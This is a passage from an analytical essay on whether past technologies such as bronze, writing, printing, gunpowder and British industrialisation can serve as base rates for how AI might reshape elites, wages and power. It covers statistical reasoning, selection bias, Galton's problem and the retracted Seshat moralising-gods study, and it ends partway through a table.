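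These cases illustrate the model but don't test it well. A historian could call Britain's elite secure, because landowners dominated Parliament, or contested, because parties and elections limited what any government could do. The model predicts innovation either way. Nicholas was an absolute monarch, so someone who didn't know his railway policy might well have classed him as secure and predicted that he would build railways. Acemoglu and Robinson knew the outcomes when they chose the cases. A forecaster would need to measure how secure an elite is before the elite decides whether to allow innovation.

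### How long did landowners stay richest?

The best-known evidence on British fortunes comes from the historian W. D. Rubinstein. *Families, firms and the rich* (2011), a history blog post, reproduces his counts of people who left at least a million pounds when they died. The periods differ in length, so the table also gives approximate rates per decade.

| Year of death | Landed millionaires | Other millionaires | Landed, per decade | Other, per decade |
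|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1809–1858 | 75 | 9 | 15 | 2 |
| 1858–1879 | 33 | 30 | 15 | 14 |
| 1880–1899 | 32 | 59 | 16 | 30 |

The number of landed millionaires per decade barely changed after the middle of the century, although the post concludes from the totals that it fell considerably. Businessmen overtook landowners over these years, but landowners didn't become poorer.

Income figures suggest a similar date. According to *Families, firms and the rich*, 866 landowners received at least £10,000 a year in rent in 1873, and 76 received at least £50,000. The historian Harold Perkin estimated that 338 businessmen had profits of £10,000 or more in 1850, and 26 had £50,000 or more. By 1880 the figures for business were 987 and 77, close to the 1873 figures for land.

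Counts of fortunes at death are probably biased towards businessmen, because official probate valuations left out land for most of the century. Rubinstein had to estimate landed wealth separately, and family trusts hid some of it. *Golden Dolly*, the London Review of Books' review of his later directory of the rich, gives the example of the Duke of Sutherland, who died in 1833. He left a million pounds, not counting his one and a half million acres, and the reviewer thinks he was worth at least seven times that amount.

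The newly rich were not mainly factory owners either. Finance supplied between 20 and 40 per cent of the millionaires whose wealth was not in land, whereas textiles, the industry most closely associated with the Industrial Revolution, supplied only about 10 per cent. Someone who correctly predicted in 1780 that machines would create a new elite might still have been wrong about which city it would be based in.

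The old and new elites grew closer more through landowners going into business than through the familiar route of a successful manufacturer buying a country estate and turning his sons into gentlemen. Nicholas (2003), in *Businessmen and land ownership in the late nineteenth century*, examined the estates of 295 prominent businessmen and found that few owned land on a large scale, and that those who did kept only a small part of their wealth in it. By contrast, a quarter of all peers were company directors by 1896, some of them because promoters thought a lord's name would help to sell shares.

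### Cheap grain

Cheap transport was the technology that finally hurt landowners. Railways carried wheat from the American prairies to the coast, and steamships took it across the Atlantic. The economic historians Kevin O'Rourke and Jeffrey Williamson found that wheat cost about 58 per cent more in Liverpool than in Chicago in 1870, but only about 16 per cent more in 1913. British farmers had to sell at the lower price, and their landlords eventually had to accept lower rents. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) shows real rents rising slowly from 1770 until the agricultural depression of 1873 to 1896, when they levelled off and then slumped.

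The new supply of grain was a structural consequence of railways and steamships, but who lost income from it depended on trade policy. In 1846, Britain's Parliament, which landowners still dominated, repealed the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain. Germany and France raised grain tariffs from the 1880s and protected their landowners from much of the fall in prices.

The losses were also uneven, with small landowners suffering far more than great ones, who often had mines, town property or shares. According to a review in the London Review of Books, David Cannadine's history of the British aristocracy places the peak of landed wealth, power and status in 1870, followed by a long decline. Probate records suggest a later date for wealth, since the personal fortunes of hereditary peers as a group did not clearly fall until after the First World War, when the government doubled the top rate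 of death duty to 40 per cent. Political power declined at a different pace, with the House of Lords losing its veto over most legislation in 1911.

In Britain, a business elite had formed by about 1880, roughly a century after the first successful cotton mills. Landowners lost their position later, over several more decades. If AI followed the same pattern, the heads of AI companies could become enormously powerful long before any existing elite lost its position, but the British case doesn't show that the interval has to be so long.

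### The weavers and Ricardo's arithmetic

The new machines affected workers very differently depending on their trade. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* describes how the spinning machines of the 1770s put home spinners out of work but made yarn so cheap that many of them could take up weaving instead. Power looms arrived about a generation later and created relatively few factory jobs for the weavers they displaced. Cotton handloom weavers' average earnings fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to less than 100 by 1820, while factory workers earned about 120 pence throughout.

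The power loom may not have caused all of that fall. In 1813 Britain had only about 2,400 power looms, compared with some 200,000 handloom weavers. Plain weaving was easy to learn, so high pay during the boom years had attracted too many people to the trade, and soldiers returning from the Napoleonic Wars added to the numbers. But the looms did make a recovery impossible. Kishtainy notes that weavers in Manchester were still working up to 18 hours a day in the middle of the century.

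In 1819 David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he changed his mind and supported his new view with a worked example. A pamphlet by the economist John Barton, which Ricardo cited, may have influenced him as much as the weavers did.

A capitalist has £20,000. He has £7,000 of it in buildings and tools and uses the other £13,000 to support his workers for a year. They produce goods worth £15,000, so he can replace the £13,000 and keep £2,000 as profit. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 from the goods, which leaves £5,500 to support workers the following year. His capital is still £20,000, and his profit will still be £2,000 if the machine is productive enough, but he can now employ fewer than half as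 many people.

Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He thought cheaper goods would let owners save more out of the same profit, and that these savings would eventually pay for new jobs. He did not say how long this would take.

### Engels' pause

Robert Allen estimated that output per worker across the British economy rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent, and that between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. He called the first period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as the pause was ending.

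Allen's explanation resembles Ricardo's. Better technology raised the demand for capital, and labour could not easily replace it. Every new job in a growing town required housing, streets and drains as well as a workplace. Allen estimates that a 10 per cent change in the relative cost of capital and labour altered the amount of capital per worker by only about 2 per cent. Scarce capital therefore earned high returns. The rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the 1850s, and profits grew from about a fifth of national income to over two-fifths.

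Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so landlords and capitalists had to finance investment. Allen estimates the relationship as follows:

Share of national income invested = 0.138 × share going to rent + 0.196 × share going to profits

If rent and profits each receive 20 per cent of national income, investment is about 6.7 per cent. If rent falls to 10 per cent and profits rise to 40 per cent, investment is about 9.2 per cent. High profits eventually ended the pause in wage growth because capitalists invested part of them, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with productivity.

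Allen also ran the model with parts of the history removed. Without faster technical progress, neither incomes nor inequality rose. Without population growth, the pause in wage growth disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip so many extra workers. But wages rose after 1860 even though the population kept growing quickly, so neither cause was enough alone.

The transition period is the time between a technology's first wide use and the point at which most people affected are better off. If industrialisation's transition period began around 1800, it lasted about forty years on these figures, and many weavers died before it ended.

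### Did owners take the gains?

Forecasters have taken Allen's figures as a warning that AI could enrich owners at workers' expense for decades. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, thinks they are using the wrong example. He recalculates the rise in output per worker as 39 per cent instead of 46. The 12 per cent rise in wages comes from an earlier series by Charles Feinstein, and Allen's own preferred series gives 18 per cent. Together, these changes narrow the gap between output and wage growth from 34 percentage points to 21.

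His main objection is about prices. Suppose a weaver in a mill makes 10 yards of cloth a week, which sell for 2 shillings a yard, and earns 10 shillings. A better loom lets him make 20 yards, but competition halves the price. The mill still takes in 20 shillings and he still earns 10. His output has doubled and his wage buys no more bread or lodging, but his employer's share hasn't grown, because the gain has gone to people who buy cloth.

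Britain exported much of its cloth, so foreign customers received some of the benefit. The price of British exports relative to imports fell by 44 per cent between 1801 and 1840. To calculate labour's share of national income, Crafts therefore compares wages with the prices of what Britain produced, not what workers bought. On this measure labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860. Profits rose from 17.2 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31.3 per cent in 1860, while landowners' share fell by a similar amount. If Crafts is right, capitalists' larger share came mostly at the expense of the old landed elite, which was still very rich.

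Other economic historians are more optimistic about wages. Gregory Clark estimates that real pay rose by 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35 per cent. Clark concludes that workers gained more than capitalists. Allen replies that Clark's series also shows a pause in wage growth, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the newer series.

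Allen and Crafts agree that workers' living standards rose very slowly. On Crafts's figures, real pay rose only about 12 per cent in the fifty years to 1820, and some of that may have come from longer hours. But the population was growing by more than 1 per cent a year, over twice the rate that the earlier economy could sustain without wages falling. Crafts calculates that such growth would once have cut wages by about a quarter. Machines may therefore have prevented a steep fall in wages, though the people working beside them may still have experienced the change as a disaster.

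Productivity also grew slowly, and steam added little to national productivity before 1830. This makes the period a poor basis for predicting what a rapid spread of AI would do to wages. The dispute over labour's share is harder to resolve because it depends on price indexes for a period with patchy records, but Crafts's reason for using producers' prices is sound.

### Heights and deaths

Wages don't measure living conditions, so historians have also used the heights of soldiers and convicts, since children who are hungry or often ill grow less. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory found in *Height, Health and History* (1990) that British men born in the 1830s and 1840s were shorter than those born a little earlier. John Komlos thinks the decline began in the eighteenth century. The data have a serious weakness, because most British soldiers were volunteers. If good civilian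 jobs attracted the taller and healthier men, recruits could become shorter even if the population did not.

Death rates are better evidence of living conditions in the towns. In 1841 the statistician William Farr calculated that life expectancy at birth was 45 years in Surrey and 26 in Liverpool. Across England it rose from about 36 years in the 1780s to about 40 in the 1820s, then barely changed until the 1870s. Families that moved to mill towns for higher wages often accepted a greater risk that their children would die. Wage figures that leave this out make industrialisation look better for workers than it was.

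Spinning cotton by machine did not make dirty water and crowded housing inevitable. Towns could have built sewers earlier, but somebody would have had to pay for them, and most of the people who drank the water could not vote. In his Nobel lecture, *Institutions, Technology, and Prosperity*, Acemoglu (2025) argues that the division of resources in a society depends on its institutions as well as its technology, and that people can also change that division by choosing different technologies. Politics has a much smaller role in Allen's model. The two accounts are compatible if capital accumulation made higher wages possible and political reform affected how much workers benefited.

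### Why did elites concede the vote?

Acemoglu and Robinson explain the spread of democracy as a concession that rich elites make when they fear a revolt and when repression would be worse for them than democracy. Elites would otherwise keep power to themselves, because they expect poor voters to tax them. They could try to prevent a revolt by promising reforms, but the poor have reason to doubt a promise that elites can break once the threat has passed. Extending the vote is more believable because it gives people a way to defend the reforms later.

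Industrialisation could tip the balance in several ways. A new government can divide an estate among peasants, but it can't easily divide a working factory, and owners can threaten to invest their money elsewhere. Voters therefore have less to gain from confiscation and elites have less to fear from voters. Industrialists may also want their taxes to pay for schools if they need educated workers. City crowds can gather quickly near the seat of government, and a state that depends on mass armies has to arm the people it excludes. (Garfinkel has extended this reasoning to automation, which could weaken several of these pressures.)

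Britain provides some support for the idea that the threat of revolt led elites to extend the vote. In 1819 about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand reform, and cavalry charged into them, killing up to 18. The government responded with more repression. In 1832, after much wider disorder, Parliament gave seats to cities such as Manchester and raised the electorate to about one man in five. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places close to the riots of 1830 and 1831 became more likely to elect supporters of reform. These rioters were farm labourers, many of whom smashed threshing machines, so the threat of revolt mattered even without an urban crowd.

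The other pressures fit the British dates poorly. Allen notes that literacy and schooling hardly increased during the Industrial Revolution, and Parliament did not set up a national system of elementary schools until 1870, three years after it gave the vote to many urban workers. Britain had no conscription until 1916. A mass army may help explain why all adult men got the vote in 1918, but it can't explain the reforms of 1832, 1867 and 1884.

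Fear of revolt doesn't explain the timing of every reform either. In the 1840s the Chartists, a working-class movement, collected millions of signatures demanding the vote for all men, and Parliament turned them down. In 1867 the unrest was milder, but the Conservatives and Liberals were competing for new supporters and ended up roughly doubling the electorate.

Other countries raise larger doubts. Germany was one of the world's leading industrial powers by 1900, and all its adult men could vote for the national parliament, but the emperor still chose the government. Most white men in the United States could vote by the 1830s, when most Americans still worked on farms. In 1893 New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections. Its economy relied largely on wool and meat exports, and nobody feared that women would revolt.

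## How much can be inferred from so few episodes?

A forecaster who wants a base rate for how new technologies affect elites has to count past episodes, and there are few. The table below scores five of the best known. "Scarce input" means whatever people who wanted to use the technology found hardest to get.

| Episode | Scarce input | Who controlled it | New elite formed? | Old elite displaced? | Time taken | Confidence |
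|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze, western Asia | Tin, and the routes it travelled | Rulers of places that traders had to pass | Probably: kings in Anatolia | None known | Several centuries | Low |
| Writing, Mesopotamia | Trained scribes | Temples and palaces | Disputed: scribes | No | Unclear | High that rulers came first, low on the scribes' standing |
| Gunpowder, western Europe | Money for fortresses and armies | Kings | Yes, in France: families who bought royal offices | Disputed: great lords | About 250 years | Moderate |
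| Printing, Europe | Skill in casting type, at first | Printers | Weakly: leading booksellers and learned societies in London | Yes: Catholic clergy in Protestant areas | 40 years for the clergy, a century for the booksellers | Moderate for the clergy, low for the booksellers |
| Industrialisation, Britain | Capital | Landowners, financiers and manufacturers | Yes: businessmen | Yes, eventually: landowners | A century for businessmen, several more decades for landowners | High |

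Printing and industrialisation each displaced an elite, while bronze and writing apparently did not, so whether most of the five episodes displaced an elite depends on gunpowder. Great lords in western Europe lost the power to make war on their kings, but their families stayed rich and served as officers in the new armies. Historians who agree on every fact could still classify this case differently. One who thinks the lords remained an elite will count two displacements in five and conclude that elites usually survive new technologies, while one who thinks that losing a private army means losing control over force will count three and conclude that they usually don't.

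Writing is the hardest episode to classify for elite formation. A few senior scribes held high office, but they depended on rulers who could dismiss them. If a forecaster counts these scribes as a new elite, then new elites formed in all five episodes; otherwise, they formed in four. Someone applying a stricter standard might also exclude the London booksellers, leaving three.

The table also weakens the claim that people who control a scarce input become rulers. Only the Anatolian kings and the British businessmen look like newcomers who rose to power this way. European kings ruled before they bought cannon, temples ran Uruk before they trained scribes, and printers never became rulers.

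### From five cases to a probability

Suppose a forecaster counts the scribes and scores elite formation as present in five episodes out of five. The simplest way to turn this into a probability is to assume that major technologies form new elites at some fixed underlying rate, and that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely before anyone looks at the history. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. If the outcome occurred in s episodes out of n, the chance that it will occur in the next one is:

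(s + 1) / (n + 2)

When all five episodes produce a new elite, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 6/7, or about 0.86, that the next one will too. The rule never gives certainty, because a short unbroken run can happen by luck. If the underlying rate were only 0.7, all five episodes would still produce a new elite about one time in six.

The underlying rate also remains very uncertain. After five out of five, the probability that it lies below some value x is x⁶, which reaches 5 per cent when x is 0.61. A perfect record is therefore just about compatible with about four in ten major technologies forming no new elite.

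Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Assumption | Chance for the next case | 5th percentile of the underlying rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five out of five, all independent | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| One episode rescored, so four out of five | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Five out of five, but worth only two independent cases | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Five out of five, but an even chance that AI is outside the class | 0.68 | – |

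The last row averages 0.86 with 0.5, on the view that a forecaster who knows nothing about how AI behaves outside the class should treat the outcome there as equally likely to occur or not. If all three changes apply at once, the record counts as 1.6 occurrences in two cases, which gives 0.65. Averaging that with 0.5 gives about 0.58.

Given these figures, the count gives little reason to be confident that AI will or won't create a new elite, so anyone who is confident needs other evidence.

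The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. Suppose a forecaster initially believes that technologies form new elites only a quarter of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen one formation in four cases. After seeing new elites form in all five episodes, she would estimate the rate at 6/9, or 0.67. That is 19 percentage points below the estimate of the forecaster with the uniform prior, a gap that thousands of cases would nearly eliminate.

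### Choosing episodes because they were disruptive

People usually compare AI with technologies they already believe transformed society, and rarely with ones like spectacles or the wheelbarrow. Their finding that such technologies tend to transform society therefore reflects how they chose the examples.

The essay *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* shows how this can happen. When first asked about the near-term effects of the essay's five technologies, ChatGPT listed benefits, such as cheap, strong tools from iron. It listed harms only after the writer asked a leading question. The essay also names vaccines, sanitation, refrigeration, washing machines and bicycles as technologies that helped people almost immediately, but treats them as exceptions that need explaining.

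An estimate of how often important technologies do harm at first should also include the five beneficial ones. Counting only the five harmful technologies gives a chance of 0.86 that the next one will too, while counting all ten gives 0.5. ChatGPT suggested that the printing press was also beneficial, but the writer disagreed because of the religious wars that followed it. One person's judgement can therefore change how an invention is counted.

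The table of elites has the same weakness. It omits iron, the stirrup and the alphabet, none of which clearly created a new elite. Adding them would change the record from five out of five to five out of eight, and lower the estimated chance that the next case creates a new elite from 0.86 to 0.60. These three attracted attention only because some scholar once claimed that they had changed who held power. Nobody has made that claim about most inventions, and counting those would lower the figure much further.

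A forecaster could reply that advanced AI would by definition do most of the cognitive work that people are paid for, so it should be compared with the great technologies and not with washing machines. That is a fair reason to narrow the class, but the forecaster then has to define "great" by something other than the outcome, such as the share of workers whose jobs a technology changes. If technologies are included because they overturned elites, they can't be used as evidence that great technologies tend to overturn elites.

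### Survivorship

Masoud Makrehchi, a computer engineer, draws a much more comforting pattern from history in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*. He asks whether AI might bring a singularity, a break after which familiar trends and institutions no longer work, and compares it with seven earlier upheavals: writing, printing, the Black Death, the exchange of crops and diseases after Columbus reached the Americas, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. He argues that none was a true singularity, because all eventually became governable through new norms and institutions. He expects AI's typical effects to be governable too, though he thinks its most extreme risks might not be.

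Only people whose civilisation survived can compile such a list. Suppose that each of the seven events had a 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation. Civilisation would survive all seven about one time in five, and historians would then find that all seven upheavals became governable. They would find the same record if the risk had been zero. Near misses are better evidence of the danger, because people survive to describe them. Historians can learn more about the danger of nuclear weapons from false alarms and crises than from the absence of nuclear war so far.

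The exchange after Columbus shows the bias on a smaller scale. Makrehchi says it caused enormous changes in population that states and markets nevertheless absorbed. But during those changes the Spanish destroyed the Aztec and Inca empires, and disease killed a large part of the population of the Americas. Officials of those empires would probably not have called the result governable. The states that absorbed the changes were mostly the ones that gained from them.

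The word "eventually" is also a problem, because a prediction without a deadline is hard to disprove. Makrehchi himself says that writing spread over centuries and that people took decades to learn to govern printing. He also proposes five tests to apply to AI itself, including whether AI systems improve their own training without human oversight and whether labour markets and laws adapt within years. Unlike a list of survivors, those tests could reveal a break from the past.

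Histories of elites suffer less from this bias, since historians can survive an elite's fall. But records survive unevenly, and often by accident, as the Mycenaean tablets did. A ruling group that kept its accounts on perishable material, or lost power quietly, is much less likely to be in any sample.

### Societies that borrowed from each other

In 1889 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage and descent customs among several hundred peoples. The economist Anthon Eff describes it as the founding work of statistical research across cultures. After hearing it, the statistician Francis Galton asked how far the customs were independent, since some peoples might have taken them from a common source, making them "duplicate copies of the same original". Researchers now call this Galton's problem.

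According to *Galton's Problem as network autocorrelation*, neighbouring or related societies tend to resemble one another because peoples split, migrate and copy, and this can create convincing but meaningless patterns. For example, countries with many IKEA shops have won many Nobel prizes, largely because the Nordic countries have plenty of both. Counting Sweden, Denmark and Norway separately makes the link look stronger without adding much evidence. Careful selection may not remove the problem. Anthropologists designed the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample to contain reasonably separate societies, but Eff's tests suggest that even these are not completely independent.

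The five episodes in the table are also closely related. Bronze and writing spread through the same part of western Asia, and the merchants of Assur used written letters to run their tin trade. Guns and printing presses spread through the same European kingdoms in the same centuries, and both had already changed Europe by the time Britain industrialised. One could reasonably treat the five as two cases, ancient western Asia and Europe after about 1400.

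A standard formula gives the effective number of cases, meaning how many independent observations a set of related cases is worth:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of cases and r is the average correlation between them, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are copies. Five cases with a correlation of 0.375 provide as much evidence as 5/2.5, or two, independent cases. Nobody has measured the correlation between bronze and gunpowder, so 0.375 is only an illustration. Longer lists help little, because a hundred episodes with the same correlation would provide only as much evidence as 2.6 independent cases.

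One episode from an isolated region can be stronger evidence than several from Europe, where societies influenced one another. The Inca developed their knotted-cord records without contact with Mesopotamia, so they provide a second, independent test of whether large states need records. Japan is a less independent test of gunpowder's effects, because Portuguese traders brought the guns.

### Several causes at once

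Historians often use methods that John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century to compare a few cases. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) explain one of them, the method of agreement, with an example of four students who go to the school nurse. One had eaten pizza, coleslaw and a cookie; another a hot dog, french fries and coleslaw; another pizza and coleslaw; and another french fries, coleslaw and chocolate cake. Coleslaw is the only food that all four ate, so it is the suspected cause.

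In *Small N's and big conclusions*, the sociologist Lieberson (1991) showed that this reasoning assumes a cause always produces its effect, nobody has made a mistake in recording the facts, there is only one cause, and causes don't change each other's effects. If two students had bad pizza and the other two had a virus, the coleslaw could be harmless. If one of them forgot to mention an ice cream, we might blame the wrong food. Lieberson thought these assumptions were usually unrealistic for social life, but unavoidable for anyone using Mill's methods on a small number of cases.

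Cheap grain, free trade, a wider electorate and higher death duties all contributed to the decline of British landowners. These causes also changed each other's effects. For example, cheap grain hurt landowners much less in Germany, where tariffs protected them. To separate four causes that may each be present or absent, a researcher would ideally compare all sixteen combinations, but five episodes can supply at most five of them.

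It is especially misleading to assume that a cause always produces its effect. In *States and Social Revolutions*, the sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that foreign threats helped cause the great revolutions. The political scientist Barbara Geddes criticised this argument using data from more cases. The political scientist Jasjeet Sekhon finds that Geddes is right if Skocpol meant that foreign threats always lead to revolution, but that Geddes's own data support Skocpol if she meant only that they make revolution more likely.

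Counterexamples can refute a strict law without ruling out a tendency. Suppose, as an invented example, that revolutions follow one in eight periods of foreign threat and one in fifty calm periods. Most threats then don't lead to revolution, but a threat still makes revolution about six times as likely. Similarly, Venice had printing presses and stayed Catholic, which refutes the claim that printing always brings down the Church but doesn't show that printing had no effect. To estimate a tendency, a researcher has to know how often the outcome occurs without the supposed cause. Lists of famous technologies don't provide this, because they include no societies that the technology never reached.

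### Which class does AI belong to?

Any case belongs to many classes at once, and each may have a different base rate. An insurer estimating how long a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will live could use figures for men his age, for smokers or for marathon runners, and each would lead to a different estimate. The insurer could look only at smokers who run marathons, but there may be too few of them for a reliable rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and have not agreed on a general solution.

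The narrowest reference class for AI, machines that do most cognitive work, has no past examples, so forecasters have to choose a wider one. ITIF draws its reassuring record from the last two hundred years of technology. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* uses a handful of great revolutions, which look more harmful, but then asks whether the right comparison is the arrival of a smarter species. The nearest example is the spread of modern humans, after which many of the large animals they met and every other human species went extinct.

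A forecaster who can't choose between classes may average them, as in the calculation that lowered 0.86 to 0.68. But the result depends heavily on the rate assumed outside the first class, and the 0.5 used there is a guess. With the same even chance that AI lies outside the class, the average is 0.48 if new elites form there one time in ten, and 0.88 if they form nine times in ten.

Evidence about AI itself can reduce the uncertainty. If AI systems turn out to need human supervisors in most jobs, earlier general-purpose technologies become a more suitable comparison class, and if not, a less suitable one. More research on steam engines would not help determine whether AI systems need supervisors.

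### Freedom in scoring

Scoring most historical episodes requires judgement, and the person scoring them often knows which result would be more interesting. The score can depend on the date chosen. In 1850, British industrialisation had produced very few millionaires outside landowning families, so an observer would have recorded no new elite, but in 1880 the same observer would have recorded one. The score can also depend on the place, since printing looks like a threat to elites in Protestant Germany and a tool of the court in Korea. Five episodes with two defensible scores each allow 32 possible sets of results.

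Scorers can limit this freedom by writing down their definitions before looking at the cases and by having several people score each case separately. If two historians independently record that the Mamluks lost power because of guns, the entry deserves more trust. If they disagree, the final estimate should reflect the disagreement. The best-known test of a large historical database went badly wrong, although such databases seem to offer a more thorough solution because they apply the same definitions to hundreds of societies.

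### The moralising gods study

Some researchers believe that religion made large societies possible. People who fear a god who punishes cheats may be more willing to trust strangers, so belief in such gods should appear before societies grow large. Whitehouse et al. (2019) tested this in *Nature* with the Seshat databank, using records from 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years, with 51 measures of social complexity and four of supernatural punishment. They concluded that moralising gods tended to appear after large increases in complexity, once a society had about a million people.

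*Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) showed where this result came from. Of the 801 observations in the original analysis, 490 (61 per cent) had "unknown" in the entry for moralising gods. The code changed every unknown to "absent", and the original paper did not mention this. Most of the unknowns came from smaller societies without writing, where nobody could have recorded such a belief, so the result in effect reflected the lack of written records in small societies.

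Treating a lack of records as a lack of belief can mislead. In the dataset, moralising gods first appear in Hawaii when Europeans arrived to write about them. Hawaiians had almost certainly believed in spirits who punished wrongdoing long before that, but every earlier century counted as one without such beliefs.

Beheim and colleagues then moved the first appearance of moralising gods back by one century in each of the 12 main regions. A century is the smallest unit of time in the data and a very modest allowance for missing records. The change reversed the result, so that complexity rose almost twice as fast after the gods appeared as before. When they dropped the unknown entries and estimated the dates from known ones, they found that the gods probably emerged between 600 and 1,400 years before their first appearance in the data.

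Only one of the 12 regions had a *known* absence of moralising gods before their first appearance. The entry, for the Middle Yellow River Valley in China under the late Shang dynasty, followed the opinion of a single expert. Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues point out in *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)* that two other leading specialists on the Shang disagree with him. Scoring the entry by majority opinion would change it from absent to present, leaving no region with a known absence.

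The critics also found that the valley's 110 entries on religion and ritual, covering about 5,000 years, came from only 16 separate observations. Research assistants had copied the rest from one period to the next. An observation about late Shang ritual, for example, supplied the entry for every later dynasty up to the Ming, which fell in 1644. This is an especially pure form of Galton's problem, because the copying happened in the database itself. When they compared entries for 12 of the valley's societies with expert answers in another database, fewer than a third agreed.

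That other database is their own project, and six members of Beheim's team are involved in it, so the critics had a rival method to defend. But anyone could check their accusation about missing data, because Whitehouse and his co-authors had published their data and the code that handled the unknown entries.

According to Retraction Watch (2021), Beheim's team released its criticism in May 2019, soon after the original paper came out. *Nature* accepted the criticism in February 2021, and that July the original researchers retracted their paper, which other publications had by then cited 49 times. In the retraction notice, the researchers acknowledged that they should have entered the gods as absent or "inferred absent" in parts of the dataset, instead of converting unknowns during the analysis, but maintained that their conclusions were still strongly supported.

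Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2021) then reported a corrected and larger analysis with the same main finding in *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*. In *Big Gods and Big Societies*, Turchin argues that farming and warfare drove both social complexity and belief in moralising gods, and that neither caused the other. He adds that data over time can rule out a causal theory if the supposed cause changes after its effect. In *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023) object to every stage of the new work and consider the question unresolved.

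Turchin's principle is sound, but it requires correct dates. If historians can detect a belief only after someone writes it down, they will date it too late in region after region, and adding more regions won't correct the error. His team may still be right about the gods, but the case for their order of events depends on how well they can infer beliefs in societies that left no texts. That inference requires historical judgement, which statistics can't replace.

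In about half of the 12 regions, moralising gods arrived through conquest or missionaries, which complicates the dispute further. *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, a reply from the original team, rejects the one-century correction as historically mistaken. That seems reasonable, since a conqueror's religion may have a fairly definite date of arrival. Beheim and colleagues therefore repeated their test on the six regions without conquest or missions and got similar results. But six cases is a small sample from a database of hundreds of societies, and about as many as in the table of technologies.

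Databases help because they make assumptions visible. Critics read the code and found that it converted unknowns to absences, and nobody could check an essay comparing AI with bronze in the same way. Databases also help when the outcome leaves physical traces, such as roads or large buildings. They are much weaker on beliefs and on who held power, because researchers often know about these only from texts.

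The choice of societies and measures can partly determine the result. *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (2022) notes that Seshat concentrates on relatively complex, settled societies. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026) uses Seshat to construct a measure of a society's capacity to process information and organise itself. Fifteen of its 38 features concern information, including scripts, written records, sacred texts and histories. Using this measure to test whether writing makes societies more complex would be partly circular, because the measure already includes writing.

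### What a single case can show

Many historians and political scientists would say that counting episodes is the wrong approach. In *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, Mahoney and Terrie (2007) argue that critics judge case studies by the standards of a different kind of research. Statisticians usually want to estimate the average effect of a cause across a large population, whereas historians want to explain particular outcomes, such as the French Revolution, and so choose cases in which those outcomes occurred. If the explanation is meant to cover only those cases, they don't have to be representative of a wider population.

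Their main tool is process tracing. The researcher follows the steps from cause to outcome within one case and looks for traces that each step should have left. The sociologist Charles Ragin similarly argues, in slides for Britain's National Centre for Research Methods, that causal processes are easiest to see in a single case and that comparing many cases can produce spurious correlations.

Mycenaean Greece shows how much one piece of evidence can change an estimate. Suppose a historian initially thinks it equally likely that the clerks' skill gave them power of their own and that they depended entirely on the palaces. Independent clerks would probably have kept writing after the palaces burned, so the historian might put the chance of finding no later trace of their script at 20 per cent if the clerks were independent and 80 per cent if they were dependent. Archaeologists have found no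 later trace, which raises the probability that the clerks depended on the palaces from 50 to 80 per cent. Counting Greece only as another case of "scribes served rulers" would leave this evidence out.

The 20 and 80 per cent figures are judgements, but people can argue about them with evidence, such as the lack of Linear B on later pottery. Flückiger and colleagues found evidence of a similar kind when they showed that tin routes predicted cities only once smiths needed tin.

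Case studies and statistics can also check each other. The Comparative Politics Newsletter (1998) gives the example of research on why democracies seem to fight one another less often than other states do. Statistical work first identified the pattern, and researchers then used individual cases to examine its causes.

The defence has an important limit when applied to AI. Mahoney and Terrie acknowledge that selection bias becomes a problem mainly when researchers extend a theory beyond the cases they studied, which forecasters always do when they argue from history to AI. The political scientists Kuehn and Rohlfing also regard case studies as poor at supporting conclusions across cases. A perfect account of how Anatolian kings grew rich from tin would show that control of a route can create an elite, and what the kings needed for it to work, but not whether controlling any part of AI could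 have the same effect.

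## Can episodes of very different size and speed be compared?

Farming took thousands of years to spread around the world, while power looms ruined Britain's handloom weavers within a lifetime. A forecaster who uses both as evidence about AI has to explain why they are comparable. Some economists compare such episodes by the growth of the world economy, and a few have used this measure to estimate the speed of the next great change.

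### Four senses of scale

One technology can be bigger than another in at least four ways. It can affect a larger share of people, raise output more, spread faster, or change institutions more deeply, for example by altering who owns land, who works for whom and who makes the laws.

The table ranks six episodes in each of these ways. Output means the value of everything the world produces, and the figures come from estimates for the years since 10,000 BCE compiled in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). The dates are the closest ones in that series to each episode. The rankings for people and institutions are rough judgements, and another historian might well reorder them.

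| Episode | Share of people affected | Rise in world output | Time taken (fastest first) | Depth of institutional change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, 10,000–3000 BCE | 1st | 3.7 times (joint 1st) | 7,000 years (6th) | 1st |
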